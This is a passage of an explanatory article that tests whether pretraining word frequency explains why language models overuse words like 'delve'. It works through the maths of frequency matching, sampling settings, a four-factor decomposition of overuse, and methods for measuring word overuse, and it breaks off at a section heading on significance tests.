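# Does pretraining word frequency explain the words language models overuse? Testing the idea without the training data

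## The overused words and the possible explanations

Chatbots such as ChatGPT use certain words far more often than people do, and "delve" is the best known of them. In abstracts on PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical papers, "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. These figures come from *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), for which Juzek and Ward, a linguist and a philosopher at Florida State University, counted words in 26.7 million abstracts.

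Their unit is occurrences per million words, or opm:

opm(word) = (number of times the word appears ÷ total number of words) × 1,000,000

Occurrences per million words (opm) can be compared across collections of very different sizes. At 0.21 opm, "delves" appears about once in almost five million words; at 14.38 opm, it appears about once in 70,000. Its frequency rose nearly seventyfold, but the word remained rare. A post on the linguists' blog Language Log, *Are LLMs writing PubMed articles?*, counts 5,526 PubMed citations for "delve" in 2024, against 108,616 for "explore".

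Some words become much more common for obvious reasons, as "omicron" did in the same years. Juzek and Ward set those aside and kept 21 "focal words" whose rise had no such explanation and that ChatGPT-3.5 also used significantly more than human authors when it wrote abstracts. "Underscores" went from 4.50 to 45.19 occurrences per million words (opm) and "intricate" from 6.22 to 44.22. The words most likely became more common in journals because researchers began to draft and edit with chatbots that overuse them. That is fairly uncontroversial, but the chatbot's own rate is harder to explain. In the abstracts that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote for Juzek and Ward, "delves" appeared at 183 opm, or about once in every 27 abstracts of 200 words.

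Language models overuse plain words as well as showy verbs. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) uses a list of 379 words that became markedly more common in PubMed abstracts in 2024, including "these" and "potential". In December 2025, half of the abstracts in that study's collection contained "these", compared with about a third expected from the earlier human trend. Overuse also occurs in other languages. Juzek compared text from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with human news writing in 34 languages, and a verb meaning roughly "emphasize" was among the overused words in 24 of them, according to the summary in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026).

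The words that models overuse change over time. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) recounts earlier findings that several marker words dropped sharply in scientific writing in early 2024, once people had learned to associate them with chatbots, while "significant" and others kept climbing. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study from the marketing firm Graphite, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses the well-known telltale expressions 29% less often than human writers. It also found that statements about what something is *not* are twelve times as common in the model's writing as in theirs. "Delve" is therefore partly a historical case, but it is still the word researchers have examined most closely, and the question of why models overuse it also applies to the words that come after it.

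The answer matters in practice because the words spread from chatbot text into human speech. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model’s Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analyzed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation, screened for unscripted speech. They found that "delve", "meticulous" and other words ChatGPT favors abruptly became more common after its release. In their experiment with 496 people, participants took up a chatbot's words after a brief chat with it.

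### How developers build a chatbot

A large language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. (Linguists who compute opm usually count whole written words, so the two units do not match exactly.) Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

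The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer runs the model over a huge body of text and, at each position, adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. Nothing in this stage rewards helpful answers or graceful sentences. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may write an answer or five more questions in the same style.

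Post-training covers everything the developer does after pretraining to turn the base model into an assistant. The developer may fine-tune the model on example answers. It may also use preference training, in which human or automatic judges compare answers and the training makes the preferred kind more likely, or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well. The result is an instruct model, the kind people talk to when they use a chatbot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the same order, with pretraining on a "proprietary mix" of data followed by post-training and fine-tuning to make an assistant. Anthropic also engages workers who, among other tasks, select the answers they prefer.

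Word frequency in the pretraining text is a natural first explanation for overused words, because a model has to get word frequencies roughly right to predict the next token well. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) supports this. All the models it tested went through phases in which their predictions overfitted to the frequencies of short token sequences, and the sequences grew longer as pretraining went on. After a model has trained on trillions of tokens of text, one might well expect its odd word frequencies to come from that text.

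### The puzzle and its candidate causes

Juzek and Ward ask why a model uses these particular words so much more than people do, a question they call "the puzzle of lexical overrepresentation." They list the following possible explanations.

1. The pretraining data. The focal words are too frequent by the standard of human abstracts, but perhaps not by the standard of the text on which OpenAI pretrained ChatGPT. The model may simply be keeping to the rates it found there.
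2. The fine-tuning data. Developers show chatbots sample dialogues so that they pick up the form of a conversation. If those samples are full of "intricate", the model may carry the word into everything else.
3. The architecture. Something in the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, might favor some words over others in a way that nobody has yet recognized.
4. The algorithms. A tokenizer, for instance, cuts text into tokens, and a developer's choice of one tokenizer over another might tilt the output.
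5. Context priming. Models adjust to genre, and a request for scientific prose may call up "delve" because the model associates the word with science.
6. Human feedback. If evaluators rate answers with "delve" in them more highly, preference training will push the model toward the word.
7. Settings and anything else, such as the temperature at which the chatbot runs.

Some of these explanations would themselves need explaining. If the architecture or the tokenizer were the cause, we would still need to know why it favors "delve" and "underscore" over "probe" and "stress". Context priming has the same problem, as Juzek and Ward note, because the model must have learned the association from something. The association could have come from the pretraining data, if the scientific text there uses the word often, or from evaluators who prefer scientific writing to sound a certain way.

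Temperature can make a word too frequent even when the model's probabilities match the data. Suppose that at some point in a sentence the model assigns "delves" a probability of 60% and "explores" 40%, and that these match the data perfectly. At a temperature of 1, the program picks "delves" 60% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, it first squares both numbers and rescales them to add up to 100%, so it picks "delves" 69% of the time. The related setting top-K discards all but the K most probable tokens, which also favors tokens that were already probable. Neither setting can do much to raise the frequency of a word that was improbable to begin with, so they seem more likely to have amplified a seventyfold or hundredfold excess than to have caused it.

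The explanations are compatible, and Juzek and Ward expect that several contribute. For example, a word might be slightly favored in academic prose, evaluators might like it a little, and a low temperature might exaggerate the result. Their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), reports evidence that human feedback is at least part of the cause and leaves the other factors open. The pretraining data may therefore contribute even when there is evidence for human feedback, or when a word's frequency in the data is lower than the model's rate.

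### What the frequency explanation claims

The first candidate, the frequency explanation, is that a model overuses a word because the word is similarly common in its pretraining data.

According to the frequency explanation, "delves" occurs in ChatGPT's pretraining data often enough to account for how often the model writes it. The word certainly occurs there, as nearly every English word must, but its presence alone would not explain the overuse. If the explanation is right, ChatGPT appears to overuse the word only because we compare its writing with biomedical abstracts, and its usage would look ordinary next to the text it learned from.

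People often say that a chatbot's habits "come from the training data". This claim is looser than the frequency explanation and much harder to get wrong, because post-training uses data too: sample dialogues, answers that judges have ranked, and often text that the developer's own models wrote. Finding an overused word in abundance in a company's training data would not support the frequency explanation if the abundance was all in the post-training data.

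With GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began using goblins often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to answers with creature words. The habit then spread to answers outside that personality. Staff also found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for the later GPT-5.5. OpenAI attributes such habits to the reuse of rewarded outputs in fine-tuning, which makes the next model more likely to use the same words, and not to web pages that mention goblins often.

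The two kinds of data are getting harder to tell apart. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the new model's sources, but doesn't specify which stage of training used it. Chatbot text also accumulates on the open web, where crawlers collect it. In an interview for Science Friday's *‘Delving’ Into The ‘Realm’ Of AI Word Choice* (2025), Juzek said today's output "will become tomorrow's training data". A word that one model picked up in post-training can therefore be common in its successor's pretraining data. Frequency might then explain why the successor overuses the word, but not how the overuse began. ChatGPT-3.5 is a cleaner case, because it predates most of the chatbot text on the web.

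### Testing the idea without the data

Anyone with the pretraining data could easily test this by counting "delves", dividing by the total number of words, and comparing the result with the model's rate. Outsiders cannot do this for a closed model, meaning one whose developer does not publish the training data.

The EU's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but the summary for GPT-6 Astra is not detailed enough to work out how often a word appears. It gives the amount of text as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest option on the form, and names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It describes the rest only in broad categories, such as private datasets from third parties, data from users, synthetic data, and material that OpenAI and its vendors created.

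Other developers are no more open about their training data. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), reports that most providers mention Common Crawl without saying which version they used, and that none identifies the specific websites it crawls. The version matters because each Common Crawl release holds different pages. Even knowing the release would not be enough to count how often a word appeared in training, because developers filter the pages, remove duplicates, and can draw more heavily on some sources than on others.

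Releasing a model's weights, the internal numbers that training produced, does not help much either. Anyone can then run the model and measure its output, but the weights do not come with the training text. Alibaba and DeepSeek both release weights, and they scored only 26 and 32 out of 100 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which found training data to be as opaque as in earlier years.

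Researchers therefore use a substitute test with three steps.

1. Measure the output. They have the model write a large amount of text of a known kind, such as scientific abstracts, and compute the opm of each word of interest.
2. Measure reference corpora. These are collections of human writing that can stand in for the hidden data, either because the developer probably trained on them or because they resemble what it trained on. Researchers compute the opm of the same words there.
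3. Compare the two rates. If the word is about as common in the reference corpora as in the model's output, the frequency explanation gains support. If it is far rarer in all of them, the explanation loses support.

When Juzek and Ward did this for ChatGPT-3.5, most of the 21 focal words were much more frequent in the model's abstracts than in any of the four collections they tried. The second step is open to dispute because it depends on how well the stand-ins match text that nobody outside the company has seen. A defender of the frequency explanation can reply that the hidden data are different, but "delves" would have to be dozens of times more common in them than in research abstracts, news text or Wikipedia.

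## What the frequency explanation predicts

Pretraining pushes a model toward the word frequencies of its training text. In models of one design, once training has converged, the average probability the model gives a word across that text exactly equals the word's frequency there. A chatbot may still use the word at a very different rate, because the training text contains many kinds of writing and a user asks for one kind at a time. Even a perfectly trained model can therefore use a word far more often than the corpus does on average.

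### Why predictions match word frequencies

Suppose the pretraining text has N tokens. At position i, the context cᵢ is the earlier text that the model can see, and xᵢ is the token that actually comes next. Developers adjust the model to lower its cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) × Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | cᵢ)

The loss is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that come next. A token with a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token with a probability of 1% adds 4.6.

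To produce probabilities, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and rescales the scores so that the results add up to 1. In some models the score of a token w has two parts. One part, a(w, c), depends on the context. The other is a bias b(w), a single adjustable number that stays the same in every context:

p(w | c) = exp(a(w, c) + b(w)) ÷ Σᵥ exp(a(v, c) + b(v))

The sum at the bottom runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. Now raise b(w) very slightly. At positions where w comes next, the loss falls in proportion to 1 − p(w | c). At every other position it rises in proportion to p(w | c). Averaged over the text, the effects combine to:

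∂L/∂b(w) = (1/N) × Σᵢ p(w | cᵢ) − (number of times w occurs ÷ N)

Training can settle only where this derivative is zero, since otherwise a small change to b(w) would lower the loss. At that point, the average predicted probability of w over the training contexts equals the frequency of w in the training text. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) states the same condition and measures a training method's error by how far the trained model departs from it.

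The condition fixes only a token's average probability. If a token occurs once per million tokens, a model can meet the condition by giving the token a 50% chance at two positions in every million and almost none elsewhere, or by ignoring context and giving it 0.0001% everywhere. The condition also applies to tokens rather than whole words. If a tokenizer splits "delves" in two, whether the word's average probability matches its frequency depends on how well the model predicts the second piece after the first.

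Many current models have no output bias, which makes the match approximate. In these models the score is a product of two lists of numbers, one for the token and one, h(c), for the context. Setting the derivative for the token's numbers to zero gives

Σᵢ (p(w | cᵢ) − [xᵢ = w]) × h(cᵢ) = 0

where the square bracket is 1 if w came next and 0 if it did not. The model's errors for w now cancel only after weighting by h(c). But if some combination of the numbers in h(c) stays nearly constant from one context to the next, it does the work of a bias, and the unweighted errors nearly cancel as well.

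Models store overall word frequencies with or without an output bias. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) connects the bias parameters near the output of two older models, BERT and GPT-2, with word frequency. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) reports that the models it tested did not learn to use the bias this way on their own. *The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) examines the output weights of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. In every family, a single direction in those weights was enough to approximately reconstruct the token frequencies of the Pile, a public collection of training text. Snapshots of the Pythia models taken during training show that the direction was missing at the start and appeared within a few thousand steps.

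### Overall frequency and frequency in context

The derivation averages p(w | c) over the contexts in the training text. A chatbot's rate of writing w is also an average of p(w | c), but over the contexts that arise in use, which consist of users' requests and the model's reply so far. If these contexts differ from those in the training text, the two averages will generally differ too, even if p(w | c) is perfect for every context.

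Statisticians distinguish a word's marginal frequency, its rate in the whole text, from its conditional frequency, its rate within a certain kind of context. Take an invented training text of a billion words:

- 990 million words are general web text, where some word occurs 600 times, or 0.606 opm.
- 10 million words are scientific abstracts, where it occurs 400 times, or 40 opm.

The word occurs 1,000 times in all, so its marginal frequency is 1 opm. A perfectly trained model passes the previous section's test, since 0.99 × 0.606 + 0.01 × 40 = 1. If its users ask only for abstracts, it will write the word at 40 opm, forty times the corpus average, even though it has made no error.

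This effect has a limit. Abstracts make up 1% of the invented text, so even if all 1,000 occurrences were in abstracts, the word's rate there would be 100 opm. In general, a word's rate in a genre that makes up a share s of the training text can be at most 1/s times its average rate, so the limit is high for small genres.

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) uses the term "context shift" for this mismatch between mixed training text and the formal, explanatory prose that users mostly ask for. Mahapatra had 13 models write on 15 topics and compared their writing with samples of human text on 24 features of style. "Delve into" occurred about 0.6 times per million tokens in a sample of the Pile and 4.2 times per million in a sample of Dolma, another open training corpus. The base model Llama-3.1-8B produced the phrase at about 178 times the rate in the Pile sample.

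That is a large excess for a model with no post-training, but it is unclear how much of it comes from context shift. All 15 prompts asked for expository writing, and Mahapatra did not count the phrase separately in the expository part of the Pile, which would be a better baseline. The Pile's rate is also based on only about 18 occurrences in 30 million tokens. Meta pretrained this Llama model on different data after ChatGPT's release, so that data may have included some chatbot prose. Mahapatra describes the mechanism as consistent with the results but not causally verified.

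There is better evidence that context matters more than overall frequency once a text is under way. Liu and colleagues split each prediction into two factors:

p(w | c) ∝ f(w)^λ × L(w, c)

Here f(w) is approximately the token's overall frequency, L(w, c) is everything the model draws from the context, and the exponent λ measures how strongly overall frequency directly affects the prediction. λ was higher after "In this world, we can find the" than after "In the Louvre, we can find the". In Wikipedia passages, λ started high and fell as the text went on. It stayed high when Liu and colleagues shuffled the tokens, so the fall came from information in the text, not its length. Halfway through an abstract, the frequency of "delves" on the web as a whole should therefore matter less than its frequency in sentences like the one the model is writing.

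### How temperature and top-p change the rate

Decoding, the step that turns probabilities into text, can change a word's rate further. In the first section's example, a low temperature raised the most likely word from 60% to 69%. A low temperature also makes unlikely words rarer. Suppose that after "This paper" a model gives "examines" 50%, "presents" 30%, "explores" 16% and "delves" 4%. At a temperature of 0.5, "delves" drops to about 0.4%.

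Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top candidates whose probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. In this example, "examines", "presents" and "explores" add up to 96%, so "delves" can never appear when p is 0.95.

Two words with the same average probability can therefore fare quite differently. A word that is a strong favorite in a few contexts gains from these settings, and one that is an outsider in many contexts may nearly vanish. There is also a limit on the gain. At a temperature of 0 the program always picks the top candidate, so a word that leads with probability p rises to 100%, a factor of 1/p. To rise a hundredfold, it would have to lead with a probability of only 1%, and a context in which no candidate does better than that must be very unusual. (This holds the contexts fixed. In practice each chosen word also changes the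 contexts that follow it.)

In *GRAFT*, Yang and Pan (2026) measured the effect on rare words as a class. They generated text with GPT-2, a base model, and calculated the share of words that occur less than about ten times per million in general English. Such words made up 11.49% of human web text.

| How the program picked tokens | Share of rare words |
|---|---|
| From the full probabilities (temperature 1) | 14.60% |
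| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 10.06% |
| Top-K, K = 50 | 5.56% |
| Always the most probable token | 0.00% |

The zero is an extreme case, since none of the text produced that way passed Yang and Pan's quality checks. Still, the model is the same in every row, and the more the program favors probable tokens, the fewer rare words appear. A chatbot that writes "delves" hundreds of times too often goes against this trend.

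### Splitting the overuse into four factors

An accounting identity keeps these effects apart. Take five rates for the same word, all in opm: in the reference corpus, in all the training text, in the part of the training text that belongs to the requested genre, in the base model's output and in the instruct model's output. On the left, "output" means the instruct model's rate:

log(output/reference) = log(training/reference) + log(requested genre in training/all training) + log(base model/requested genre in training) + log(instruct/base)

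This is true by construction, because adding the logarithms multiplies the ratios and every intermediate rate cancels. To illustrate with more made-up rates, the invented word from the two-genre example could occur at 0.5 opm in the reference corpus, 50 in the base model's abstracts and 200 in the instruct model's.

| Term | What it measures | Factor | log₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| training/reference | Stand-in gap: how far the reference corpus misses the word's rate in the real training text | 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 | 0.30 |
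| requested genre/all training | Context shift: how much more common the word is in the kind of text users ask for | 40 ÷ 1 = 40 | 1.60 |
| base model/requested genre | Base-model gap: how far the base model's output departs from that genre, through imperfect learning or decoding | 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 | 0.10 |
| instruct/base | Post-training effect: how much the later training stages change the rate | 200 ÷ 50 = 4 | 0.60 |
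| output/reference | Overuse ratio | 200 ÷ 0.5 = 400 | 2.60 |

The strict frequency explanation predicts that the base-model gap and the post-training effect are each near zero on the log scale, so the chatbot uses the word about as often as it appears in the matching part of the pretraining text. A matching final rate is not enough to support the explanation, because the two effects could cancel. This would happen if a base model used a word at half its rate in the matching text and post-training then doubled that rate.

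In the example, the strict explanation fails, although frequency accounts for most of the overuse. The stand-in gap and context shift account for a factor of 80, and the base-model gap and post-training effect account for the remaining factor of 5. Someone who saw only the overall factor of 400 could attribute nearly all of it to post-training, or just as easily attribute all of it to the training data.

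If the reference corpus is a collection of abstracts, the stand-in gap and context shift merge into a single ratio, the word's rate in the training abstracts divided by its rate in the reference abstracts. Suppose the abstracts in OpenAI's training data used "delves" as often as PubMed abstracts did in 2020, at 0.21 opm. That ratio would be 1, and the base-model gap and post-training effect together would have to account for the entire increase from 0.21 opm to ChatGPT-3.5's 183 opm, a factor of about 870.

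The formula also makes "genre" look more definite than it is. A defender of the frequency explanation could narrow the requested genre from abstracts to abstracts in a certain polished style, and then to abstracts by authors who like "delve". Each narrowing increases the context shift and shrinks the base-model gap, until no result could contradict the explanation. For a fair test, researchers have to choose the genre before they count the word. They also have to run the base and instruct models at the same temperature and top-p, or they will mistake a difference in settings for an effect of post-training.

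### Whether base models keep to their training frequencies

The strict explanation assumes a small base-model gap. There is good evidence that base models track word frequency in general, but less evidence that they match the frequency of individual rare words.

Frequency is among the first things a model learns. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes models whose predictions approached the plain word-frequency distribution early in training and then moved away from it as they began to use the preceding word. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen followed the process much further in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They took over 1,400 snapshots of models with up to 12 billion parameters and tried to predict the probability each one gave to words in ordinary sentences. They used three simple quantities:

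- the word's overall frequency
- its probability given the four words before it
- its similarity in meaning to the context

Together, these three quantities explained up to 98% of the variance early in training, when the influence of overall frequency peaked. That influence then fell, and it fell further in larger models. After the earliest steps, the three quantities always explained at least half of the variance. Even late in training, the models gave common words somewhat more probability than the preceding four words warranted. This bias favors words like "explores" over words like "delves", so it should make the overuse of "delves" slightly harder to explain.

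More recent base models show the same dependence on frequency. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) built grammatical sentences from common, rare and very rare words, from "Victoria finds this book" to sentences about songsters and bhikkhunis. In all seven base models they tested, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, the average probability per word fell steadily as the words became rarer (rank correlations of 0.979 to 0.993). They took their frequencies from a general word list, not the models' training data, so the result shows that models respond to rarity but can't show that they match any particular rate.

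In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) pretrained models from scratch on different text collections. The models did better on a multiple-choice benchmark when the word frequencies of their training text were closer to those of the benchmark. When the researchers selected documents from a single collection to bring the frequencies closer, accuracy rose mainly on the targeted tasks. This is indirect evidence about word choice, because the models were scoring given answers, not writing their own. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the effect survives post-training.

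Language models also reproduce quite well how word frequency falls from the most common words in human text to the rarest, according to *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (2021). But that curve would stay the same if two rare words swapped frequencies, and the frequency explanation is about particular words.

The errors are larger for rare material. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, 2022) made an artificial language whose probabilities they could compute. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences, treated its output as the language, and trained new models on a million sentences of that output. The new models gave too little probability to sentences they had not seen, especially the rarer ones, and too much to malformed sentences. More training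 data reduced the shortfall but did not eliminate it.

Something similar may explain why GPT-2 produced 27% more rare words than human text contains when Yang and Pan sampled from its full probabilities. Strings missing from the dictionary were more than four times as common as in human text. A 27% error across a whole class of words is small compared with a factor of several hundred, but a class average can hide much larger errors for individual words.

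The usual training method introduces an error of its own. Most developers use Adam or a close relative, which divides each adjustment by a running estimate of recent adjustment sizes. When a rare token finally appears, that estimate jumps, and the upward push the token should get shrinks. Kar shows that the token then settles below its true frequency, by an amount that depends on

κ = (1 − β₂) ÷ (q × B)

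where q is the token's frequency, B is the number of tokens in each training batch and β₂ sets how slowly the running estimate fades. In a simplified model in which the token arrives at regular intervals, its predicted probability ends up at κ ÷ (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)) times its frequency. At κ = 1 that is 77%, and at κ = 10 about 3%. In a small language model that Kar trained with Adam at β₂ = 0.95, the rarest tokens typically got about a fifteenth of the probability they should have had. Raising β₂ to 0.999 almost removed the bias.

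Large-scale pretraining uses batches of millions of tokens, which keeps κ small for all but the rarest tokens. For a token as rare as "delves" was in 2020, a batch of four million tokens and β₂ = 0.95 give κ ≈ 0.06 and a shortfall of about 1.5%. It is not yet known whether the effect is measurable in large models, but it would make them use rare words less often.

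## Measuring which words a model overuses

Juzek and Ward measured ChatGPT-3.5's overuse of words to choose their 21 focal words. In a later method, a model finishes texts that people began, and researchers compare its endings with the original ones. The two methods rank words quite differently, and some of the most striking ratios depend heavily on how the researchers counted.

### How Juzek and Ward chose the 21 words

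The 26.7 million PubMed abstracts contain more than 5.2 billion words. Juzek and Ward compared each word's occurrences per million (opm) in 2020 with its opm in the first months of 2024, and kept the roughly 7,300 words whose increase was significant in a chi-square test. They worked down from the largest percentage increase, each judging the words independently. They removed irrelevant items, such as year numbers, and words with an obvious reason to rise, such as "metaverse". If they disagreed about a word, they kept it. They stopped when they had 50 words whose increase was unexplained.

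A word can become more common for reasons unrelated to chatbots. "Mash" became ten times as common, though ChatGPT isn't known to overuse it. Juzek and Ward therefore needed a sample of ChatGPT's own writing. They drew 10,000 abstracts from 2020 at random and gave each one to ChatGPT-3.5 with the instruction "Summarize it in a couple of sentences." Then they gave the model each summary as notes, with the prompt "Please write an abstract for a scientific paper, about 200 words in length". The two steps imitate a researcher who pastes in a paper's main points because ChatGPT could not yet process the whole paper.

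ChatGPT declined a few requests, which left 9,953 generated abstracts. Of the 50 words that had risen in frequency, 21 were significantly more frequent in the generated abstracts than in the human originals. These 21 became the focal words.

### What the selection and the prompts could distort

Juzek and Ward knew which years they were comparing, and people online were already discussing "delve" and "intricate". When they judged which increases were unexplained, they may have favored words they expected to find. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, reduced this risk. They used fixed numerical thresholds to select words whose frequency had risen, put those from 2013 to 2024 in one alphabetical list, and separated style words from content words without seeing the years. Their 319 style words for the first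 half of 2024 include "intricate", "showcasing" and "realm", so expectation alone can't explain why those three are among Juzek and Ward's focal words.

A word's frequency can rise by thousands of percent only if it starts close to zero, so ranking words by percentage increase puts those that were rare in earlier human abstracts at the top. These are the hardest cases for the frequency explanation. A word as common as "potential" cannot get near the top, even though the share of abstracts containing it in 2024 was 4.5 percentage points higher than Kobak and colleagues expected from the earlier trend. The explanation could therefore fail for "delves" and still hold for "potential".

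The prompts may have distorted the rates too. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote each abstract from its own summary, so a word the model overuses could enter in the summary and carry over. The summary was also only a couple of sentences long, which is too little detail to fill 200 words, so the model had to add general statements, where "underscores" fits easily. The generated abstracts differ from human ones in ordinary vocabulary as well. "Results" occurs at 4,075 opm, against 1,722 in PubMed as a whole, and "data" at 979 opm, against 1,735. The prompts could plausibly double a word's rate, but it is hard to see how they could multiply it by several hundred.

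Kobak and colleagues object to using any generated text to measure overuse, because researchers have to guess which model scientists use and how they prompt it. Their own method avoids this guess by using only published abstracts. But the abstracts mix human and chatbot writing in unknown proportions, so researchers can't use them to calculate how often the model itself uses each word, which the frequency test requires.

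### Comparing two endings of the same text

The split-halves method does not use a summary. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, split each of 42,000 PubMed abstracts from 2012–2021 at the sentence boundary nearest its middle. They gave models the first half and compared the models' continuations with the real second half.

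Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, applied the method to news writing from 2020 and 2021. The news collection consists of shuffled single sentences, so Juzek cut each sentence near its midpoint. Juzek then gave GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4.1, up to 100,000 first halves per language. The English prompt was "Provide a continuation of this English news text, without preamble, continue directly".

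The journalist and the model continue the same opening, so if it mentions a hospital strike, both write the rest of a news sentence about a hospital strike. The human endings therefore serve as a reference corpus that matches the request in topic and genre, which removes most of the context shift. Pretraining frequency could then explain a large excess of a word only if news sentences in the pretraining data continue with that word far more often than these news sentences do.

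The match is imperfect because the model also reads an instruction to act as a helpful assistant, which the human writers did not. The human text taken from each abstract is also always its second half, so words typical of openings are unlikely to appear. This makes "delves" harder to study, since a phrase like "This article delves into" would typically open an abstract.

The texts all predate ChatGPT, so the human side of the comparison contains no chatbot prose. But the models probably saw many of these texts in pretraining and may partly reproduce the real endings. That would make the measured overuse too low, although Juzek notes that nobody can determine the direction of the effect without knowing the training data.

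### The log prevalence ratio

Juzek takes a 12-token window from each news ending and records only whether a word occurs in it. The fixed length prevents a model from scoring higher just because it writes more. Recording presence also limits the effect of a single repetitive text. For example, Juzek and colleagues note that if two abstracts prompt a model to repeat "EuroQol", the name of a health questionnaire, many times, its raw count rises sharply, but its window count is only two. In *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026) take four windows from each text to get a steadier estimate.

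Let c be the number of windows that contain a word and N the total number of windows. The smoothed prevalence is

ℓ = (c + ½) ÷ (N + 1)

and the log prevalence ratio (LPR) is the natural logarithm of the model's prevalence divided by the human one:

LPR = ln(ℓ_model ÷ ℓ_human)

The added ½, known as Jeffreys smoothing, acts as half an imaginary occurrence. Without it, any word missing from the human endings would have an infinite ratio. N is the same on both sides, so N + 1 cancels. The top two entries on the English list then work out as follows:

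| Word | Human windows | Model windows | Ratio | LPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| additionally | 0 | 421 | 421.5 ÷ 0.5 = 843 | 6.74 |
| emphasize | 16 | 5,180 | 5,180.5 ÷ 16.5 = 314 | 5.75 |

"Additionally" ranks first, but its ratio depends heavily on the ½. A single human occurrence would have cut the ratio to 281 and the LPR to 5.64, below that of "emphasize". One more human occurrence of "emphasize" would have lowered its LPR only from 5.75 to 5.69.

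The human count of zero for "additionally" is also suspicious. The word occurs at 15.21 opm across the English news corpus for 2020 and 2021, so the human windows, which hold about 1.2 million tokens, should contain it about 18 times. The most likely reason they don't is the way Juzek cut the sentences. "Additionally" usually opens a sentence, and the human windows contain only the second halves of sentences, whereas the model can finish the sentence and start another. Against the whole news corpus, the model's rate of roughly 350 opm is about 23 times the human rate, which is still a large excess but far below 843 times.

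"Emphasize" passes the same check. At 17.94 opm, it should occur about 22 times in the human windows, close to the 16 that Juzek found. GPT-4.1-mini used it in more than 5% of its continuations. It is better evidence of overuse than "additionally", despite its lower score.

Ranking words by the difference between the two prevalences instead puts "and", "the" and "this" at the top of the English list, with "emphasize" fourth. Juzek and colleagues used the difference for PubMed abstracts, where "these", "to" and "suggest" ranked highest. Differences favor common words, while rare ones like "delve" stand out when ranked by ratio. The frequency explanation has to account for both kinds of word, but large ratios are the harder test.

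### Small counts and word forms

Ratios are unstable when either count is small. Juzek therefore sets a word's LPR to zero unless the word appears in at least 20 of the model's windows. There is no such minimum for the human side. Of the top ten English words, seven have no human occurrences and two have only one each. "Revolutionize" appears in 59 model windows and no human ones, for a ratio of 119. Its rate in the news corpus implies between one and two expected human occurrences, which would put the ratio nearer 35.

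Percentage increases have the same weakness. In their follow-up study, Juzek and Ward compared a Llama model's writing before and after post-training. "Nuanced" increased by 8,342%, from 0.6 to 51.4 opm, but 0.6 opm was about one use in the whole sample, and a second use would have halved the percentage. "Radar" increased by 2,590% because several of the sampled abstracts discussed radar and only the post-trained model used the word in its continuations.

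ChatGPT-3.5's rates for the focal words vary in reliability too. They are all multiples of about 0.67 opm, which implies a sample of about 1.5 million words. The rate for "surpasses", 4.03 opm, is therefore based on only six uses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 8.8 opm. The rate for "delves" is based on 273 uses, which gives a range of about 162 to 206 opm, so the model clearly overuses it.

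The ratio also depends on what counts as one word. Juzek and Ward counted inflected forms separately when they chose the focal words, because a form's part of speech is not always clear. The 21 focal words come from only 14 dictionary words, or lemmas, and four of the 21 are forms of "delve". The factor of about 870 is for "delves" alone, which has the highest ratio of the four. For the four forms together, the rates are 218 and 1.03 opm, a factor of about 210.

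The split-halves studies count lemmas and separate them by part of speech, so that "patient" the noun and "patient" the adjective don't mix. The software that does this makes mistakes. In Juzek's Spanish list, six of the top ten entries are plural nouns, such as "organizaciones" and "empresas" (companies), that never appear in the human counts. Journalists almost certainly used the word for "companies" somewhere in 100,000 sentence halves. More likely, the software reduced the plural to the singular in the human text and sometimes failed to do so in the model's.

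### Significance tests on very large samples

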